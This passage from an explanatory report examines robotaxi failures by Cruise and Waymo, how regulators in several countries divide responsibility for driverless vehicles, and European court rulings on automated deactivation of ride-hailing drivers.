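The worst known failure of this kind happened when a car run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, moved after it had stopped. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane, and fled. The Cruise car braked but hit her too before stopping.

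The software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and started to pull over, which was its normal response to such an impact. The woman was underneath the car, and it dragged her about 20 feet before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, because it clears the lane and protects the passengers. Here it was dangerous because the software didn't detect that someone was under the car. A human driver might have made the same mistake, but most people who had just hit a pedestrian would get out and look before moving. The car's first stop was the right response, and it did the additional harm by moving again, although Tandon and colleagues blame the sudden stop.

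Cruise's dealings with regulators made matters much worse. Its staff met California's DMV the day after the crash and played a video of it. They knew about the dragging but didn't mention it. The DMV later said that the video it saw had ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that employees had tried to play all of it, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly.

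| Date | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing |
| 26 October 2023 | Cruise pauses its driverless cars across the country |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalls 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash, and its chief executive resigns |
| September 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports |
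| November 2024 | Cruise admits submitting a false report to NHTSA and agrees to a $500,000 criminal fine |
| December 2024 | General Motors stops funding the robotaxi business |

Cruise could fairly easily correct the software fault by programming its cars to stay put after a crash like this one, but restoring the regulators' trust was much harder. The DMV took 22 days to suspend the permits, and in that time other Cruise cars with the same fault carried passengers. An official who had clearly seen the dragging on 3 October could have acted at once. Tandon and colleagues call for stricter reporting and review of crash footage, which seems to be the most useful lesson from this case. A company should have to hand over the complete recording and describe in writing every movement the car made.

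### Teaching cars to take instructions

Most of Tandon and colleagues' other proposals would make cars better at cooperating with people on the street. They want cars to recognise police gestures, understand spoken instructions such as "pull over at the curb", and estimate how likely they are to have understood correctly. They also suggest using the federal Work Zone Data Exchange, which publishes lane closures and detours in a form software can read, although many areas don't supply data to it. If a car still gets stuck, a remote worker could guide it or drive it out of the way.

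In one cited study, software recognised almost 97% of traffic controllers' gestures, in about 0.6 seconds, under controlled conditions and with a standard set of gestures. Smoke, rain or a passing truck would make the task harder. Recognition also wouldn't have prevented the Waymo collision described above, because the car had interpreted the officer's gesture correctly but also had to retain the instruction until the officer changed it.

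Cars that take instructions from people on the street could obey the wrong person. A prankster in a high-visibility vest might send one down a closed road, or a thief might make one pull over. Tandon and colleagues think that cars should assess whether the person giving instructions has the authority to do so, but this is hard even for people. For now, it would be safer for a car to obey almost anyone who signals it to stop, and to require more evidence of authority before it crosses a barrier or runs a red light.

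The paper reviews these methods but doesn't test whether they would have prevented any of the 11 incidents. Some probably would have, since an ambulance crew that could tell a car to reverse would lose less time than one that had to move it by hand. But none of the proposed gesture or speech commands would have helped the woman under the Cruise car.

### School buses and the limits of a software fix

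When Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses in the autumn of 2025, the company could correct every car with one update. The Austin school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then continued while a student was crossing the street.

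NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo in October 2025. It knew about one incident at first, but Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA (2025) considered it very likely that there had been others. This inference was reasonable because hundreds of robotaxis, unlike human drivers, share the same software and may all make the same mistake.

The cause was a conflict between two rules. Waymo had designed its cars to stay out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and this feature had caused no such trouble until an update released on 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved on.

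Waymo says the first known case occurred on 22 September, when one of its cars slowed to 5 mph and then passed a school bus whose stop arm was still out. Its engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October its Field Safety Committee, an internal group that reviews incidents, decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular update. The rollout to all 3,067 affected cars began on 5 November and finished on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. Waymo reported 12 related citations and no collisions.

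The Austin district soon doubted that the fix was enough. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, since Waymo was installing it until the 17th. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* reports that Waymo declined.

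The district had the best evidence of the danger but no power to close the streets to Waymo. Its proposal would have been cheap and quick to carry out, because it required only a map of schools and their timetables. It would have missed many bus stops, since buses pick up children all along their routes, but it would have reduced the risk while everyone waited to see whether the software worked.

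More incidents followed. According to the NTSB, another Waymo in Austin passed a bus on a special-needs route two days after the remote agent's wrong answer of 12 January 2026. The fix had corrected a rule that made waiting cars move on, which was unrelated to the agent's error.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to investigate whether a recall had worked. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified occurred after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo told Reuters that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March 2026".

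NHTSA's statement is strong evidence that the problem continued, but weaker evidence that the fix had no effect. The update was finished only eight weeks after the first known case, and the query came about 50 weeks later. NHTSA gave no total, so suppose, for illustration, that there were 20 incidents in the first period and 25 in the second. Most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by 80%, from 2.5 to 0.5. Even in this example, cars would have illegally passed buses 25 times after the company reported that it had corrected the fault.

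Waymo's statement is also compatible with NHTSA's, because most of the later incidents could have happened between November and March. But a car can pass a bus without getting a citation, as the first known case shows, and schools were closed for part of the time since March. Monthly counts of how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars encountered and how many they passed would be more informative. Waymo could get both counts from its own records, and school districts could check some of the results against footage from their bus cameras.

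Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board, a separate internal group, looked at how often human drivers also pass stopped school buses. Waymo said it believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. That may be true, and it would be a good reason not to take the cars off the road altogether, but a known fault should still be fixed. Relying on software to correct a fleet also carries a risk, since an ordinary update had caused this fault.

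### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's problems on freeways involved nearly every intervention in the first table. The company began freeway service in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. The first part of the timeline comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), another Waymo filing, and the counts for October and November come from Rivers.

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | How people responded |
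|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, six times | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has better information about closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area | Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day |
| 8 June | – | Waymo decides on a recall |
| 16 to 29 June | – | Waymo updates all its driverless cars |
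| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes | – |
| 9 November | Three more | – |
| 11 November | – | The DMV bars driverless Waymos from California's freeways, and Waymo pauses freeway rides everywhere |
| 19 November | – | Waymo files a second recall, with no finished remedy |

In April, Waymo treated the problem as missing information. Road agencies had planned the closures in Phoenix, so a car with an accurate list of them wouldn't have needed to read the signs. In May, cars drove between the cones. Besides failing to recognise construction zones, the software sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up as it approached the lights, that police chased it, and that he told his fiancée they were going to die in the car.

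The June update was supposed to help cars recognise construction zones, weigh them more heavily against other hazards, and slow down if they might be in one. Waymo also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. It told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, reported on 30 July that the cars would be back on Bay Area freeways within days. Both dates can be right if Waymo resumed freeway driving in other cities first. In September it added freeway rides in Austin.

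The cars then entered closed lanes another 11 times in 40 days, including on 5 November, when three cars drove into a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Waymo's freeway service had expanded by then, so the cars may not have been making the mistake more often per mile than in the spring, but the June remedy was inadequate. The DMV made the same point when it told KQED that the November incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

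Waymo could have stopped its freeway rides at any time, and in May it restricted them within a day. In November it waited until the 11th, the day of the DMV's order (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). An earlier pause would have prevented three cars from entering closed lanes on the 9th. Potter reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which may explain the delay. That description is hard to accept after two earlier freeway restrictions and a recall for much the same problem.

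The company says that none of the incidents in October and November caused a collision or an injury, and that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A low crash rate is important evidence about the service as a whole, but it doesn't show that the cars are safe around road workers. People working behind cones rely on traffic staying out of the closed lane, so a car that enters it at speed endangers them even if it doesn't hit anyone. Keeping the cars off freeways deals with this danger and leaves the rest of the service running.

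Philip Koopman told the *New York Times* that California's response was "more of a firm hand than we've seen before", according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). He expected it to hurt Waymo's airport business most, because passengers going to an airport usually want to take the freeway. That gives the company a strong financial reason to solve the problem, but also to return to freeways as soon as it can, so it matters who decides when the cars are ready.

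After the May incidents, Waymo made that decision itself. In California, the DMV now has to agree. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the DMV's order applies to Waymo's permits for both driverless service and driverless testing. The order has no end date, and Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo can end its voluntary pause in Arizona, Florida and Texas when it likes, unless officials there object.

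At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy for all 4,488 cars in the second recall, and its only safeguard was to keep them off freeways. It continued to test on freeways with people at the wheel.

Those tests may produce little evidence if the cars simply drive around. Suppose the test cars cover a tenth of the freeway miles that the driverless fleet did. If their driving had not improved, they would enter a closed lane about once every 36 days. If the entries happened independently, the chance of going 30 days without one would be about 44%. The real chance is probably higher, because several entries tend to happen on the same night. Waymo could learn much more by deliberately sending its test cars past real closures with different layouts of cones, signs and lights, and it could give the DMV the result of every approach.

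## Whom does the law put in charge of an automated vehicle?

Traffic law assumes that every car has a driver, who has to obey the signals and pays the fine if she doesn't. Nobody in a robotaxi has that role, so lawmakers have to divide the driver's duties among the company that makes the driving system, the company that runs the cars, and the people who assist the cars remotely. Britain, Germany and California have each done this differently.

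| Question, for a robotaxi | Britain (main provisions not yet in force) | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as the driver? | Nobody in the car | Nobody | Whoever "causes the autonomous technology to engage" |
| Who must be able to intervene? | A licensed operator | A technical supervisor | Remote staff |
| Who answers for a traffic offence? | Usually the company behind the driving system | Unclear for fines; the vehicle's keeper pays for damage | The manufacturer receives a notice |
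| Who may withdraw permission? | The Secretary of State | The federal vehicle authority, or the state authority that approved the area | The DMV |

### Britain's self-driving entity

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle passes the self-driving test only if it can travel safely and legally while its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) would fail however well it drove, because the owner has to monitor it. It seems a robotaxi would also fail if someone in a control room had to watch the whole trip, ready to press a stop button.

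The Act requires the government to write a statement of principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or texting.

Each authorised vehicle must at all times have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the self-driving test. The company must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. A public register would name it, so nobody would have to work out after an offence which of several suppliers was responsible.

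Some cars will drive themselves for part of a trip, with a person in the driver's seat who can take over. The Act calls this person the "user-in-charge". Under section 47, she does not commit an offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven while its automated feature is engaged. If the car speeds while she reads, the self-driving entity is responsible. She keeps a driver's other responsibilities, such as being qualified to drive.

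When the car needs her to take over, it must issue a "transition demand" that she can perceive, give her enough time to prepare, and keep driving safely until that time runs out. It must also deal safely with her failing to respond. Under the Act as originally enacted, her immunity continues after she takes the wheel if an offence results from what the car did before the handover, unless her own driving afterwards fell below a careful and competent standard and contributed to the offence. This protects her from becoming Elish's "moral crumple zone" when the software hands over too late to avoid a crash.

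A robotaxi has no user-in-charge. Instead, the government may set up a licensing scheme for operators, who would have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. One company could be both the operator and the self-driving entity, as Waymo probably would be. If a fleet company buys its driving system from another firm, different firms would hold the two roles.

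The government could suspend an authorisation while it investigates a suspected problem, and a single traffic infraction is enough grounds. It could also order a company to prevent similar infractions, compensate road users, or pay a penalty that may depend on its turnover. Compensation can cover "inconvenience or annoyance", so people stuck behind a robotaxi could in principle receive compensation if the vehicle had broken a traffic law or its company had breached a requirement.

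The strongest penalties are for misleading the regulator. If a company withholds safety information or gives false information, and someone then dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident that accurate information would have warned about, the person the company nominated as responsible for the information can face up to 14 years in prison. So can senior managers who consented to the offence. This seems a better deterrent than the $500,000 fine Cruise paid for its false report, because a large company can treat a fine of that size as a minor cost.

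None of this applies on British roads yet. The official online text still marks the whole of Part 1, which contains the authorisation and licensing schemes, as "prospective", and the government can't authorise any vehicle until the statement of safety principles takes effect. Carrilho's policy summary, updated in September 2026, gives 2027 as the government's target for full implementation. In June 2025 ministers said they would bring forward pilots of driverless taxi and bus-like services to spring 2026, using a separate permit scheme in the same Act. A pilot can test the cars, but it won't show how well the division between entity and operator works, because that depends on regulations that are still to come.

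### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has had a law for driverless vehicles since 28 July 2021. It allows them in defined operating areas, but a natural person must carry out "technical supervision" and be able to intervene in an emergency, according to *Sondernewsletter Autonomes Fahren*, a summary by the law firm Luther.

The Road Traffic Act requires that the supervisor be able to switch off the driving system from outside the vehicle and approve manoeuvres. It also requires the vehicle to drive without a person constantly watching it, so her job is much more like a Waymo agent's than a safety driver's.

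Suppose a delivery lorry blocks a narrow street and a driverless shuttle could pass only by crossing a solid white line.

1. The shuttle recognises that continuing would break a traffic rule and brings itself to a minimal risk condition.
2. It proposes a manoeuvre, such as going around the lorry, and sends the supervisor data about the scene.
3. She decides whether to approve the manoeuvre.
4. If she approves, the shuttle carries it out itself.

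She can also prescribe a manoeuvre of her own, but the vehicle has to check it and reject it if it would endanger anyone. Her other duties are to switch the system off when it signals that this is necessary, respond to warnings about its condition, and contact the passengers if the vehicle stops in a minimal risk condition.

This arrangement is clearer than questions and answers because the supervisor knows what the vehicle will do if she says yes. The car in Austin sent its agent a question about a school bus, and the agent may not have thought of her reply as permission to pass. A German supervisor would see a proposal to drive past the bus. She could still misread the bus's lights, but she would be less likely to misunderstand what her answer would allow.

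German law is also more specific than California's about where a vehicle should stop. An amendment from the Bundestag's committee defined the minimal risk condition as a standstill at the safest possible place, whether the vehicle stops by itself or the supervisor prompts it to. California's definition requires a stable stop but doesn't specify the place. A robotaxi stopped in the middle of a junction during a power cut might therefore meet California's definition more easily than Germany's.

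Most of the German provisions place responsibility on the vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it. Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, point out that the law focuses on keepers rather than drivers, and that a private person could hardly fulfil a keeper's duties. The keeper must maintain the vehicle and make sure that somebody supervises it. After a crash, the keeper is liable for the damage without proof of fault.

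The supervisor can also be liable if she was at fault, and the keeper's insurance must cover her. A 2026 paper by the Bundestag's research service calls technical supervision a new subject of liability and separately discusses the shift of liability towards manufacturers.

The Federal Motor Transport Authority must approve the vehicle, and an authority in the relevant state must approve the area where it operates. Each can withdraw its own approval, so a problem with one junction needn't lead to a national ban, though the authorities would have to share what they know if the problem revealed a software fault. The government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, the bill behind the 2021 law, presented fixed operating areas as a starting point.

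Germany and Britain differ most sharply on Level 3 cars. Under the German text in Haufe's *§§ 1 - 6g I. Verkehrsvorschriften*, a person who activates the automated function and uses it to control the car is still the driver, even when not steering by hand. She may turn her attention away but must stay alert enough to take over. The British user-in-charge would be immune for the same trip. The British rule is clearer when the software makes a sudden mistake, because nobody has to work out afterwards whether the user should have noticed it.

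### California's rules of April 2026

California approved new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026. A hearing paper from the California State Assembly calls them the DMV's most significant update since it first allowed driverless testing and deployment in April 2018. The rules keep the state's step-by-step permits. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that a maker of ordinary-sized vehicles must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and 50,000 without one before it can apply to run a commercial service.

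In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket because the car had no driver. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* now lets police issue a "Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance" to the manufacturer for an alleged traffic violation by a vehicle in autonomous mode. Officers could begin issuing notices on 1 July 2026, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

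The DMV's release says police can now "cite" companies, but the notice, as the release defines it, carries no fine. It is mainly useful as evidence, because it gives regulators an account from outside the company. They otherwise learn about many violations from the company itself. Officers can only report violations they see, so a car that runs a red light on an empty street at 3 a.m. will probably go unreported.

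The duties for remote staff depend on whether they assist the car or drive it.

| | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| State permit | No | Yes |
| Licence | A valid one | Valid for the past three years, with limits on points |
| Other history | – | No crash at fault that injured or killed anyone; no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years |
| Training | Certified for each type of request | Certified for each type of driving task |

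These duties come from the testing rules, and California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends them to commercial services. The licence requirement for assistants doesn't specify an issuer, so it may not prevent Waymo from using staff with Philippine licences. But the company must assign each request to someone it has trained and certified for that type of request. This check is useful as long as the certification includes realistic footage and the company fails people who misread it.

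In California, assistants must now also be able to stop the car in its path and keep it there. Waymo's phrase "advice, not control" still describes how its agents answer questions, but the ability to stop the car is a form of control. An assistant can use it only if she is connected to the car and notices the danger, and the rules don't require anyone to watch continuously.

The DMV doesn't set a minimum number of assistants. A company must describe how it decides how many to have available, and its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe) must give the average and maximum latency. Without a fixed minimum, the company can employ fewer assistants as its software improves, but the DMV has to judge from the company's description whether there would be enough of them in a blackout.

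### Emergency access, and when the DMV can step in

The new rules for emergency access address problems like those in the San Francisco blackout, when Waymo kept one dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes. Since July 2026, a company applying for a driverless testing permit has had to certify that staff who know the car's situation will answer an emergency line within 30 seconds. Emergency workers beside the car must be able to reach such staff just as quickly through a voice link. The staff must be able to immobilise the car, let the emergency workers move it, or make it move as those workers direct.

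Officials can also order a fleet to leave or avoid an area by sending an "emergency geofencing message". The company has two minutes to pass the instruction to its cars, but that deadline doesn't cover their departure, so a car stuck behind a fire engine may still be there much later. Officials need to set up the arrangement before an emergency, because a company has 30 business days after an official's first notice to explain how to send the messages.

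Companies have to report "vehicle immobilizations" every month, but the term covers only a driverless car that stops in an active lane, can't continue, and needs someone to retrieve or drive it. Of the 1,593 long stops that Waymo recorded in the blackout, at most about 64 would have counted, even if some of the others had blocked a junction for half an hour. Reports based on how long a car obstructs traffic would be more useful to the people stuck behind it.

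Besides suspending a permit, the DMV can use its testing rules to reduce the size of a fleet, limit its area, road types or hours, or require a person in the car. The freeway order against Waymo in November 2026 was one such restriction. The DMV normally gives 15 days' notice before suspending or revoking a permit, but it can act immediately against an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before it can finish investigating.

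A company can demand a hearing, and the DMV has to lift a restriction once it is satisfied that the company has corrected the deficiencies. Targeted restrictions are probably easier to use than a suspension, because an official can stop the dangerous part of a service without waiting until the whole service looks unsafe. But she may underestimate the problem. If the fault is in how a car recognises cones, banning it from freeways protects freeway crews but not people repairing a city street.

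### Federal law and the Cybercab

In the United States, the federal government regulates how vehicles are built, while states regulate drivers and how vehicles operate on the road. Federal law doesn't require a maker to get approval before selling a car. The maker certifies that the car meets the safety standards, and NHTSA can check later. In Europe, a vehicle needs type approval before it can carry passengers (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout*).

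Tesla's Cybercab illustrates that difference. On 3 September 2026, the two-seater began carrying members of the public in limited areas of Austin. It has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, which federal standards generally require. A maker can request an exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year, but Tesla hadn't announced one and appeared to be relying on its own certification. On 4 September, NHTSA said it was "evaluating the situation", and it audited the car later that month.

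An audit of certification covers the vehicle's equipment and has little to do with how well the software drives. The Cybercab could fail for lacking a mirror, even though nobody inside would use one. Because the federal standards contain no driving test for automated systems, a car that meets every equipment standard could still run red lights. NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect, but it would usually need evidence from cars already on the road.

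Self-certification gets new designs onto the road quickly and spares the government from inspecting every model. Checking compliance later works reasonably well for brakes or seat belts, whose standards describe tests that anyone can repeat. It works less well when a car's maker and the regulator may disagree about whether a standard applies, because the car carries passengers before the dispute is resolved. The Department of Transportation has proposed removing the brake pedal requirement for automated vehicles, which would settle part of that dispute in Tesla's favour.

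Congress has tried for years to pass a national law. The House passed a bill in 2017 that died in the Senate. In February 2026, a House subcommittee advanced another, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026. It would raise the cap on exemptions to 90,000 vehicles a year, require makers to prepare a safety case, and limit the states' power to set their own rules. The limit on states matters most for oversight, because the power to bar Waymo from freeways within days came from a state permit, and NHTSA issues no permits that it could restrict.

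### The UN draft and China's rules

A UN forum in Geneva writes vehicle regulations that many countries adopt, including Britain, Japan and the members of the EU. In January 2026, one of its working groups approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems and sent it to the full forum for a vote in June. The draft would require a manufacturer to have a safety management system, present a safety case, pass tests and report on its vehicles once they are in use. The draft's benchmark, a competent and careful human driver, is much like Britain's.

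A common regulation would save makers from having to prove the same thing in every country, but it would cover only the vehicle, so each country would still decide who pays a fine and who supervises the fleet. A separate treaty, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, traditionally required every moving vehicle to have a driver. Under an amendment in force since 2022, an automated driving system meets that requirement if it complies with the technical rules and the law of the country where it is operating.

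China is stricter than California on how many people must supervise a fleet. The transport ministry's trial guidelines of December 2023 allow fully automated taxis to use remote safety officers in designated areas if the city government agrees, but require at least one officer for every three cars. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty for its 3,000 cars, while the Chinese ratio would have required 1,000.

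A fixed ratio is easy to check and would have left far more staff available in the San Francisco blackout. But it doesn't depend on how often the cars need help, so a company with excellent software has to employ as many people per car as one with poor software. It also doesn't guarantee that an officer is paying attention. Someone watching three cars that rarely make mistakes can become complacent, just as a safety driver can, and has three times as much to watch.

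Chinese law on liability is partly local. Under Shenzhen's regulations, in force since August 2022, the police deal with the owner or manager of a fully automated car if it breaks a traffic law with no driver aboard. The owner or manager also pays for damage from a crash that is the car's fault, and can then try to recover the money from the maker if a defect caused it. This gives the victim an obvious person to claim from, but it may be hard on a small fleet owner who has to prove what was wrong with software they can't access.

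### One wrong answer under three laws

Suppose company A makes a driving system, and company B employs the remote staff and runs a fleet of robotaxis that use the system. One of the cars has been waiting at a red light for several minutes. Its software sends a remote assistant a query about whether the signal is broken. She looks at the footage and answers yes. The signal is actually working, and the car drives through the red light. A police officer sees it, but nobody is hurt.

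In Britain, the government could penalise company A for the infraction, assuming A is the self-driving entity. The passenger would face no penalty for the car's driving. A would avoid a penalty only if B's failure to comply with a licensing requirement "wholly caused" the infraction. If the assistant followed her training but misread the picture, B may not have breached any requirement, and A would be held responsible for a mistake by another company's employee. Even if B had used an untrained assistant, it would be hard to call B's failure the whole cause, because A's software accepted her answer.

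That result is defensible, because A designed the car to depend on such answers and can change the design. But the government hasn't yet made the operator rules, which will determine how much B has to do to prevent mistakes. The Act also doesn't give the assistant the immunity it gives a user-in-charge. If a prosecutor claimed that she had been driving, a court would have to decide whether a one-word answer counts as driving. It probably doesn't, since the equipment controlled the car's movement throughout.

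In Germany, by contrast, the car should stop at the red light, because passing it would break a traffic rule. It should then propose the manoeuvre and let the technical supervisor decide. If she approved it, her part in the violation would be clear. If the car had hit someone, company B, as keeper, would have to compensate the victim, and the supervisor might also be liable if she had been careless.

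It is less clear who would pay the fine in Germany. The duty to stop at a red light applies to a driver, and this car has none. The law requires the vehicle's equipment to obey the rules meant for drivers, but equipment cannot be fined. Company B has to make sure that somebody supervises the car, which it did. B could also argue that the supervisor had supplied a fact and never approved a manoeuvre, if the car's request was only to confirm that the signal was broken and its software then determined that it could go.

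In California, the officer could issue a notice to company A as the manufacturer, and A would have 72 hours to respond. Company A couldn't easily blame an outsider, because an assistant has to be the manufacturer's employee, contractor or designee. The DMV could then look for a pattern and restrict the permit if it found the cars unsafe. But the definition of the notice doesn't set a penalty for a single violation or identify the operator. A separate state law defines the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever causes the technology to engage. Under the DMV's rules, a passenger doesn't engage it, so the operator could be A, B or a worker at the depot.

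The answer might also change if a remote driver had taken the car through the light. The notice covers violations in autonomous mode, and a remotely driven car may not be in that mode. The officer might then have to ticket the remote driver, who could be in another state.

Whichever law applied, an investigator would want to see the footage the assistant saw, the exact question she was asked and her reply. Germany requires the keeper to store data when the technical supervisor intervenes, including when she approved manoeuvres. California requires manufacturers to preserve at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, but this car ran the light without hitting anything. The DMV could ask for the records, but the company might not have kept them.

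## Who reviews what dispatch systems decide about drivers?

A ride-hailing driver can lose her work through a single message in an app, while a robotaxi company can demand a hearing when California restricts its permit. Software often starts these driver deactivations, and has sometimes carried them out with nobody checking. European law entitles drivers to have a person involved, but courts and regulators have had to work out how much that person must do.

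### From a flag to a closed account

The process Uber used for suspected fraud is the best documented, because the company had to describe it to Dutch courts. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, software called ERAF checked drivers' activity against dozens of rules. Employees on a risk team were then meant to look at other facts and confirm or rule out fraud. WageIndicator's *March 2021* adds that two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account.

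| Step | Who acts | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Software | Rules that allow for innocent explanations |
| Temporary block | Software | A person who checks before the block takes effect |
| Investigation | Two employees | Full trip records and the driver's own account |
| Permanent closure | The same employees | Disagreement between them |
| Appeal | The company, then a court | New evidence and a reviewer who had no part in the first decision |

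Suppose the software flags a driver for five unnecessary detours in a week. A reviewer who sees only the flag and the distances will probably conclude that she was inflating fares. If he also has the GPS traces and that week's road closures, he might find that a bridge was closed. Sometimes only the driver has the evidence, such as the dash-cam footage that got one Texas driver's pay restored. The reviewer therefore needs to see which rule the driver triggered, the original trip data and her explanation, and must have the power to clear her.

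The reviewer also needs to hear from the driver before her account closes, because afterwards she has no income while she waits. Four drivers brought the Dutch case, and Uber's messages to three of them gave no details of what they had done, so those three couldn't have known what evidence to send. Uber told all four that its decision was final.

### When should a platform suspend first?

Platforms have a good argument for suspending some drivers immediately. If a passenger reports an assault, or a photo check suggests that a stranger is using a driver's account, whoever is driving could pick up another passenger within minutes. Suppose, for illustration, that a platform receives 1,000 such reports in a year and 50 of them involve dangerous drivers. If it suspended everyone reported for two days, 950 innocent drivers would each lose two days' work, but the 50 dangerous drivers would be off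 the road while someone investigated. Many people would accept that trade, especially if the platform paid the drivers it cleared for the days they lost.

The argument is weaker for fraud, because the company can later refund the few pounds a detour might add to a fare. It is weaker still for low ratings, because a driver's average falls over many trips, which leaves plenty of time for a person to look at the file.

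Uber also told the Dutch court that explaining its anti-fraud methods would help people get around them. This is a fair reason to keep exact thresholds secret, but it doesn't justify refusing to tell a driver which trips looked suspicious.

### Article 22 and the Amsterdam rulings

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to know that such decisions are being made and to receive meaningful information about the logic behind them.

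On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied these articles in three cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that then also operated in London. In the deactivation case, it found that three of the four decisions were solely automated, even though Uber said its risk team had investigated each one. Uber hadn't explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that they had contacted the three drivers. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber failed to show that the work of its team in Kraków was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account.

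In 2021, a lower court had accepted the two employees' decision as human intervention. The appeal court wanted evidence that their involvement could have changed the outcome, which is a better test than counting the people who signed off. An interview with the driver is only moderately good evidence, since the interviewer may have already decided, but it lets the driver supply facts that the software lacks.

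*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a legal commentary on all three rulings, explains that drivers in the other two cases wanted to know how Uber matched them with passengers and set upfront fares, and how the companies calculated fraud scores. The court largely sided with the drivers. It treated these as automated decisions with significant effects, and required the companies to disclose the factors behind them and how much weight each factor carried at an aggregate level. The explanation had to be complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. For a match, this might mean saying that pick-up time counts for more than a driver's rating, without revealing the formula. The companies could withhold some details to protect trade secrets, but not everything.

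The court also held that the right to this information covers only fully automated decisions. Metikoš objects that software may largely determine a decision that a person formally makes. He prefers the reading of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a similar request about a decision that was not fully automated. The narrow reading creates a bad incentive, because a company may owe the driver less of an explanation if it adds a human check.

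The EU's Court of Justice reduced this problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the business receiving it draws strongly on it. A fraud score that a risk team almost always follows might count too, but a court would have to decide whether the same reasoning applies to a score used within one company.

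The drivers did not get their explanations immediately after winning. In October 2023, a court ruled that Uber had failed to comply with the April decision and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

### The fine of August 2026

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers made between 2018 and 2022. The case began when a human rights group took a complaint from 171 French drivers to the French regulator, CNIL. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority found that no person was involved when Uber temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud, or when it deactivated them, temporarily or permanently, for low ratings.

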